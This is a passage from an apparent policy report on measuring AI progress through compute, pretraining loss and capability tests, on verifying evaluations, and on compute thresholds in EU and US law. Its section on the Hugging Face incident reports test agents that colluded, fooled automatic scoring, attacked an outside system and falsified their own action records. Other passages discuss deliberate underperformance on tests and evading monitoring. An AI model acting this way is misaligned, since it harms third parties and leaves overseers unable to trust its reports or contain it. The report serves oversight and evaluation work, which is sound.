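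Experiments avoid this problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took published training recipes and public data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs and algorithms had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

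That is probably too low for leading developers, who have private methods and improve their post-training. Patel and Han say that many advances in model design made much larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, rather than saving compute at a fixed scale. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, shows little of their benefit. But the gain from better data could shrink with scale, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text that would displace better material in a small one.

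The sixfold estimate is the most relevant for deciding when to repeat a test, because it covers all the ways in which a finished model improves. It is also the cautious choice. If the true figure is threefold, evaluators who assume sixfold will repeat some tests too early. Assuming threefold when the true figure is sixfold would leave them relying on findings that are no longer true.

### OpenAI's case for tracking loss

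Developers do not have to estimate effective compute if they can measure its result. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed measuring this result with pretraining loss, which he wants companies to use as a common measure and a basis for shared safety standards. His argument starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A program that gives the next token a probability of one half can store it in one bit, and a program that predicts better needs fewer bits. He thinks progress in training better compressors is the key to understanding how AI advances.

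OpenAI published its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code that they had not seen in training, although the figures help competitors see where the company stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The average token takes 1.4 bits to encode at a loss of 0.99 and 1.1 bits at 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

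Loss has practical advantages over capability tests. It does not hit a ceiling as question sets do, and Lorica observes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can measure it on any checkpoint within hours, without needing tools, good prompts or a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks loss is also much better than compute alone for pacing AI development, because much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

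However, loss alone does not show which abilities a model has. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could connect a loss of 0.76 with advances in mathematics only after a model had made them. Using loss to predict a dangerous ability would require capability tests at several values of loss, and would then raise the forecasting problems described in the last section.

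### What happened to OpenAI's loss in 2026

For METR, Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. A drop from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and just under one year at the new rate.

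Scaling laws predict the opposite pattern, in which loss falls by less each year if compute grows at a steady rate. A speed-up means that OpenAI's compute grew much faster than before, that its methods improved much faster, or that something is wrong with the measurements. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish the first two explanations. The difference matters for policy because a compute threshold would detect larger runs but not better methods.

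In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, in similar terms. By then the company also had far more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

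If gw is right, neither of METR's two rates is a good guide to future progress. The old one is too low because OpenAI's research was not yet showing up in its models, and the new one is too high because the company was catching up. The loss fell by 0.15 in the three and a half years or so between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model at 0.76, or roughly 0.04 a year. OpenAI's next models should help test whether gw is right. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at 0.156 a year, but a year and a half at 0.04.

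Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised the possibility that part of the speed-up could also be an artefact of the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of unseen code is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the curve. Ord also points out that newer models are trained with more emphasis on code. Their loss on code could therefore fall faster than their loss on other text, and the chart would then exaggerate their general progress.

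A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can also distort the figures. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If an old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, its total loss is 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 900, but it looks worse because its loss per token is about 0.95. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

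GPT-4o's tokenizer is unlikely to explain the drop in 2026, because the model came out in May 2024. If its tokens were longer on average, an uncorrected chart would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This would make the earlier trend look flatter than it was and the later speed-up look larger.

Capability indexes show no matching jump in early 2026. The note on output tokens by Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offers a possible explanation.

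### Kaplan's reply

In December 2026, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed OpenAI's figures as a valuable contribution. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the figures Kaplan uses to support this objection. The table lists them beside Epoch AI's public scores. The losses are OpenAI's, measured on its own code, and AECI is Anthropic's version of the capability index.

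| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

Epoch AI finds that reasoning models' scores rise by 14 points a year, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a rule against deploying models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

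Epoch AI's scores for the four OpenAI models are all within two points of Anthropic's, and its 90% ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap, so the reversal is very unlikely to be noise. But both indexes summarise benchmark results, and reinforcement learning is especially good at improving the skills that benchmarks measure, so the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 might be smaller in other kinds of work.

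Kaplan also objects that developers can change a model's loss by how they train it or format the test. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every token containing it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, even though it could be extremely capable.

A less obvious trick would be to flatten a model's probabilities. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.5, and the developer lowers it to 0.4, which is still higher than any other token's. The model's first choice doesn't change, but its loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 0.92. That increase is almost as large as the fall from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. An auditor with access to the model could undo this trick by rescaling the probabilities until the loss was as low as possible. It would be harder to detect that a developer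 had left the kind of code used in the test out of its training data.

The last objection is that developers who are barred from lowering their models' loss will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so the model may learn to get them by cheating or by deceiving whoever checks its work. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, as Lorica notes, and their models might improve suddenly once the limit was lifted.

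These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, which OpenAI did not propose. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan would track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two positions therefore differ mainly in how much weight they give to loss. Kaplan has not yet shown that his preferred measures are any harder to manipulate. According to oaoage, Anthropic describes its evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

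Any shared limit is also hard to apply across companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two loss curves fall but not their levels. A model with a loss of 0.80 at one company may be stronger or weaker than a model with the same loss at the other. A public test text would make the levels comparable, but developers might train on it, by accident or on purpose. Testers could instead use text written after every model's training data ends and correct for differences between tokenizers. Mowshowitz argues that comparisons between companies can wait, because the trend within each family of models matters most at first.

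### How much models improve at a fixed loss

If a limit held loss constant, post-training and inference would still make models more capable. To estimate how fast, Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. The method was to measure the loss of each one's base model, corrected for tokenizers, on text from after all the models' training data ended, then fit:

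index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The fit accounts for 90% of the variation in scores on Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the rate of progress. Models would gain about 14 points in two years under a cap, roughly what the best open-weight models normally gain in one.

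Ivanov also tested Ord's concern about code. Losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material were strongly correlated, and the main estimate hardly changed with the choice of text. This makes the concern less serious, but it does not rule out a problem with OpenAI's particular set of code.

Ivanov acknowledges that the estimate may not apply to closed models. It is based on only nineteen models, and restricting the analysis to one developer's models can change the result more, though 52% stays within the margin of error. The models also come from a period without a cap. If developers could not improve their pretraining, they would move staff and computing power to post-training, and progress at a fixed loss could speed up. But open-weight developers often train on the outputs of stronger closed models. A cap that covered everyone would also slow the progress of those closed models,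 so open-weight developers would have less to learn from.

OpenAI's history suggests that a cap could slow progress by much less than half. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On Epoch AI's index, scores rose from 126 to 153 between those models, a gain of 27 points in 33 months, or about 10 a year. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but scores rose from 138 to 159 between them, a gain of 21 points in only 14 months. Both comparisons include the one-time gain from the move to reasoning models. Ivanov's sample leaves out that gain because it contains only reasoning models. Developers may not find another gain of that size, but nobody could have safely ruled out the last one before it happened.

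### What each measure registers

Compute, loss and capability tests respond to different changes. In the table, "loss" means the base model's loss on general text or code.

| Change | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger pretraining run with the same methods | rises | falls | scores usually rise |
| Better pretraining data or algorithms | no change | falls | scores usually rise |
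| More reinforcement learning | rises, sometimes only slightly | no change | scores rise in the skills trained |
| More tokens or better tools after release | no change | no change | scores rise only if evaluators repeat the tests with them |
| Fine-tuning on one dangerous subject | rises very little | no change | scores rise only if a test covers the subject |
| Deliberate underperformance | no change | no change | scores fall, although the ability remains |

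A company can measure a model's loss before it can get reliable test results, so it can bring its next capability test forward if the loss falls faster than forecast. A loss that matches the forecast does not justify skipping the test after reinforcement learning.

Evaluators can make a finding last longer by recording the conditions under which they reached it. Instead of writing that models of 10^25 FLOP cannot complete a certain attack, they might write that, as of December 2026, no model with a loss above 0.80 on a given text and less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning completed it with 100 million tokens. The finding would then not cover a new model if better pretraining had lowered its loss to 0.80 or below, even with the same compute, or if its reinforcement learning had reached the FLOP limit. A model that met all the conditions would still need a new test if its developer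 had trained it on hacking exercises.

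## Running the tests safely and letting outsiders check them

Developers run most capability tests themselves, on models that nobody else can use yet, and they choose which results to publish. A regulator or customer who wants to rely on a result needs some way to check it. The tests also need safe conditions, because a model that is good at hacking may attack real systems during a test.

### What an outsider needs to confirm

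Suppose a company reports that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP solved 12% of a set of hacking exercises. An outsider would want to confirm four things before treating this result as evidence about models of that size.

| What to confirm | Available evidence | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The declared training compute is true | Chip counts, records of training runs, power use, inspections | Work on chips that nobody declared |
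| The tested model is the one people will use | A digital fingerprint of the weights, taken at the test and again at release | Whether the prompts, tools and filters are the same |
| The testers got the model to do its best | Records of the methods they tried, and a second team's score | That nobody could find a better method |
| The company left out no unfavourable results | A list of planned tests filed in advance, full logs, staff interviews | Tests that staff ran off the record |

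A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a model's weights, and it changes if any weight changes. But the best capability tests use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, so its fingerprint won't match the released model's. An outsider would have to check the training records that connect the two versions, or compare their scores on harmless questions that neither refuses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running models in a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a state from tampering.

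A second team can show that the first team's elicitation was poor by getting a higher score. But failing to get one is little evidence that the elicitation was good if the second team had only a few days or couldn't fine-tune the model.

Leaving out results can change a finding even if every published number is true. Suppose a model's true score is 40%, and a company tests it on five different sets of 100 questions but publishes only the lowest score. The standard error of each score is 4.9 points, so the lowest of the five will be about 34% on average. An outsider could catch this by comparing the published results with a list of planned tests that the company filed before testing began.

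### Checking declared compute

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that the declared work is what the chips really did and that no other chips did undeclared work. Both this study and Scher and Thiergart's assume that a government may be helping to hide a violation. Many of the same methods would work for checking companies under national law.

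Inspectors first visit data centres to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The operator keeps a record of what the chips do, and inspectors re-run parts of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors subtract the confirmed work from the total the chips could have done, and check whether the remaining capacity is enough for a forbidden run.

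In an invented example, a data centre has 20,000 H100 chips, and its operator reports 6 × 10^25 FLOP of work over 100 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed:

20,000 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That leaves about 8 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, which is too little for a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25. But if the chips averaged 45%, they could have performed 7.7 × 10^25, and the unexplained part would be 1.7 × 10^25. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of the highest utilisation an operator could achieve, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Inspectors and operators also need to agree on counting rules, such as whether discarded synthetic data belongs in the total.

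Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The first three could give precise answers, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet or no one has seriously tried to defeat it. Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon, though how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

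Hidden chips are the main gap in outside checks. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards because secret data centres may be hard to find. They also warn that a large training run could be split across several sites with around 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

Post-training is even easier to hide because it needs less compute. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero took roughly 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 hidden H100 chips could do that in about ten days, and at half that efficiency in under three weeks. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months. A company could therefore declare its pretraining honestly, copy the weights to a small undeclared cluster, and train the model there to be much better at hacking. Inspectors would be more likely to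 learn of this from an employee than by measuring power use.

### Levels of access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check the other three claims only if the developer lets them see enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Where it might be suitable |
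|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Asking questions and reading the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internals as well, such as the probability of each token | Substantial | Models with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | All internals, and the ability to fine-tune | Comprehensive | Models whose release depends on the results |

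The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the three standards mentioned in the Code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes.

Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. If a model gives a certain one-word answer 2% of the time, an AL1 evaluator needs about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An AL2 evaluator can read that probability directly. AL3 matters most for hidden abilities, because in the experiments with password-locked models, fine-tuning often recovered skills that prompting missed.

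Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator with a version that never refuses could misuse it or lose control of it. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and rooms where evaluators read documents on site.

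For outside evaluators, time matters as much as access. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some assessments last more than 20 working days, which is long enough to fix a faulty test and run it again but can delay a release. Access to models has improved since the Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

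### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because details of compute and training are commercially sensitive and other information could help attackers. Instead, outside evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

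The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

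METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can follow the part of the argument that uses Anthropic's capability index. METR estimates that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

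Much of the other evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

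Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether other experts would have reached the same conclusion from it. A second team with the same access could test METR's judgement without making the data public.

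The assessment also shows how an evaluator with access to both the public and private versions can catch a company leaving out unfavourable information, which readers of the public version alone could not do. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

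METR has criticised Anthropic before, finding in May 2026 that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse (METR, 2026). But the terms of such reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but when a company has that power, readers can't know how many other reviews it has blocked.

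Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Scientists could then form their own views, and it would be easier to spot an evaluator that was incompetent or too friendly to the company. Publishing training details would also help competitors, as Anthropic fears, so publication works better for evidence about safety practices than for compute figures.

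### Testing by government institutes

The British and American governments both have institutes that test models under voluntary arrangements. The British institute, UK AISI, tests whether models can hack and escape from sandboxes, and how well aligned they are. It sometimes does this before release, and it publishes many of its methods and results. No British law requires developers to submit their models, so UK AISI depends on their cooperation for access to the models and time to test them.

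Outsiders know much less about the American tests. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes an order in which the government asks companies to share powerful new models with it before releasing them. The government finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell which abilities the government tests for, how long it has to run the tests, or what happens if a model does worryingly well.

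The testing body is a small division of the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI may still be doing good tests, but the public cannot judge them. Private auditors may fill part of the gap. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading companies have agreed to hire some by 31 December under a White House accord.

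### When a test attacks the outside world

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent tries to exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

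Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They worked together to fool the automatic scoring, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Some also found ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

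METR's investigation had limits too. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long records to read and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. According to The Decoder, METR wants evaluators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data so that they can investigate such incidents thoroughly.

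Evaluators should consider the number of agents when they plan how to isolate a test, because each additional agent makes an escape more likely. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, a test with 100 agents has about a 1% chance of an escape. With 30,000 agents, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. These figures assume that the agents work independently. If they can communicate, an agent that finds a way out can share it with the others. Evaluators should therefore separate agents from each other as well as from the internet, and start with a few agents before running thousands.

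They should also confirm that every task is possible and keep the records on a system the agents can't reach. Someone should watch the test as it runs and be able to stop it. The agents' first messages came on 8 July and the attack began on 11 July, so close monitoring could have given OpenAI more than two days to step in.

A model tested in strict isolation may score below its true ability because it lacks its usual tools. Evaluators can reduce this problem by putting copies of the necessary software and documents inside the sealed environment. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment with current systems, and that researchers don't expect better security controls to be enough by themselves. Testing a model with no refusals and plenty of tools and tokens gives the best measure of its abilities, but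 that version is also the most dangerous one to run.

Outside evaluators face the same danger, usually with fewer security staff. After the incident, METR did an initial scan of its past tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone. Evaluators may be safer testing the most capable models inside the developer's data centre, but they would then depend on the developer for the equipment and records they use to check its claims.

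## Setting compute thresholds and moving them on the evidence

Compute thresholds place duties on developers before anyone knows what their models can do. The right threshold depends on test results from models near it and on how quickly training methods are improving.

### What the laws require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in government policy, at 10^26 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues). Developers of models above the threshold had to notify the US government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but two states have since put the same figure into law.

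The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's highest-risk class for such models. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The think tank Third Way points out that the Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in this class because of its capabilities.

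These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

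The Commission can change the EU's threshold by itself through a delegated act, without a new law. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The EU amended the AI Act in July through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), and two months later Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026)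 still gave the threshold as 10^25.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither law mentions synthetic data, which the EU counts. New York's original bill covered only models that also had computing costs above $100 million, but the final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under both laws, most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*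 (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Duties of every developer above it | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
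| Further duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments | As in California, and file a disclosure statement with the state |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August | In force since January | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Who can change the figure | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state office |

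Neither state requires a particular capability test. A large developer must describe how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and must then follow its own framework. Both laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In New York, violating the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. But a California State Assembly committee analysis notes that SB 53 sets no standards for what developers disclose, and only requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

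Three invented models illustrate these differences. A large company trains the first with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so it must evaluate the model before selling it in the EU but has no duties under either state law. A start-up with revenue of $40 million trains the second with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In California, the start-up only has to publish facts such as the model's languages and intended uses, and report any critical incidents. The third model is excellent at hacking, but training it takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below all three thresholds, so nobody has to test it unless the Commission singles it out.

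Congress is considering several drafts of a national AI law but has not replaced the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft that would restrict state laws on AI model development for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes another, from Senate negotiators, that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Illinois has become the third state with a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, though the elections could lead to a federal standard.

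### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to choose which models to examine more closely. They argue that compute can be measured before training and that a compute threshold is hard to evade. With given training methods, a developer can use less compute only by making a worse model, whereas it could deliberately lower a model's benchmark score without removing the ability. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A high threshold also spares start-ups and universities, because training costs rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The EU, for example, requires online platforms to assess their risks to society once they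 have 45 million monthly users.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude measure of risk. Compute is correlated with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Suppose that each correlation has a magnitude of 0.8, the relationships are linear, and each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8^3, or about 0.51, and compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to trigger mainly cheap, reversible duties such as notification and testing. Developers could also take some precautions from the start, such as protecting the weights, and drop them if tests showed they were unnecessary.

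Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that compute tracks risk too poorly to be a sound basis for rules. Cohere's 2024 policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds*, which draws on her essay, contrasts compute with measures such as low birth weight, which has a well-evidenced link to harm. It cites several small models that outperform much larger ones, and notes that risk also depends on the training data, the safety training and how people use a model. Cohere expects developers to design models just below a threshold, and regulators to spend too much effort on harmless large models and too little on harms that are already happening. It recommends clearer counting rules, thresholds that change over time, and other measures alongside or instead of compute.

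Some of the examples are weaker than they look because they compare models by parameter count. Cohere notes that Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama-3 8B took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon, so the gap is real but much smaller than the parameter counts suggest. Cohere's 2024 statement that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds is also out of date. By October 2025, outside analysts believed that a few models had passed 10^26, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

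Other evidence since 2024 supports Hooker, including DeepSeek-R1's high ability for its compute and o3's large gains from reinforcement learning. The Carnegie Endowment adds that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. Nobody could predict that weakness in their safeguards from a count of operations.

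The AI news site Transformer replies to such criticism in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, arguing that if regulators relied on capability tests alone, developers would have to test every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are often unknown until after release, when it may be too late. To deal with reasoning models, regulators could count compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or include any model as capable as those above the threshold. Transformer admits that the last option is imperfect, since someone would have to measure the model's capability first.

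Hooker's evidence is a strong argument against using compute to decide which models developers may release, which neither the EU nor the states do. The harder problem with using compute as a first filter is that a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested. This has become more likely as developers gain more capability from post-training that uses little compute.

To reduce this problem, Toh and Jain suggest sorting AI systems into three tiers, from widely available educational tools to frontier systems that only vetted organisations may use. Compute would set "a floor, not a ceiling", so heavy training compute would place a model in at least a certain tier, but low compute would not keep it out of a higher one. Tests of dangerous abilities would mostly decide which models belong in the top tier. Other measures would include how independently a model acts and where people use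 it, and each model would go in the highest tier that any measure indicated.

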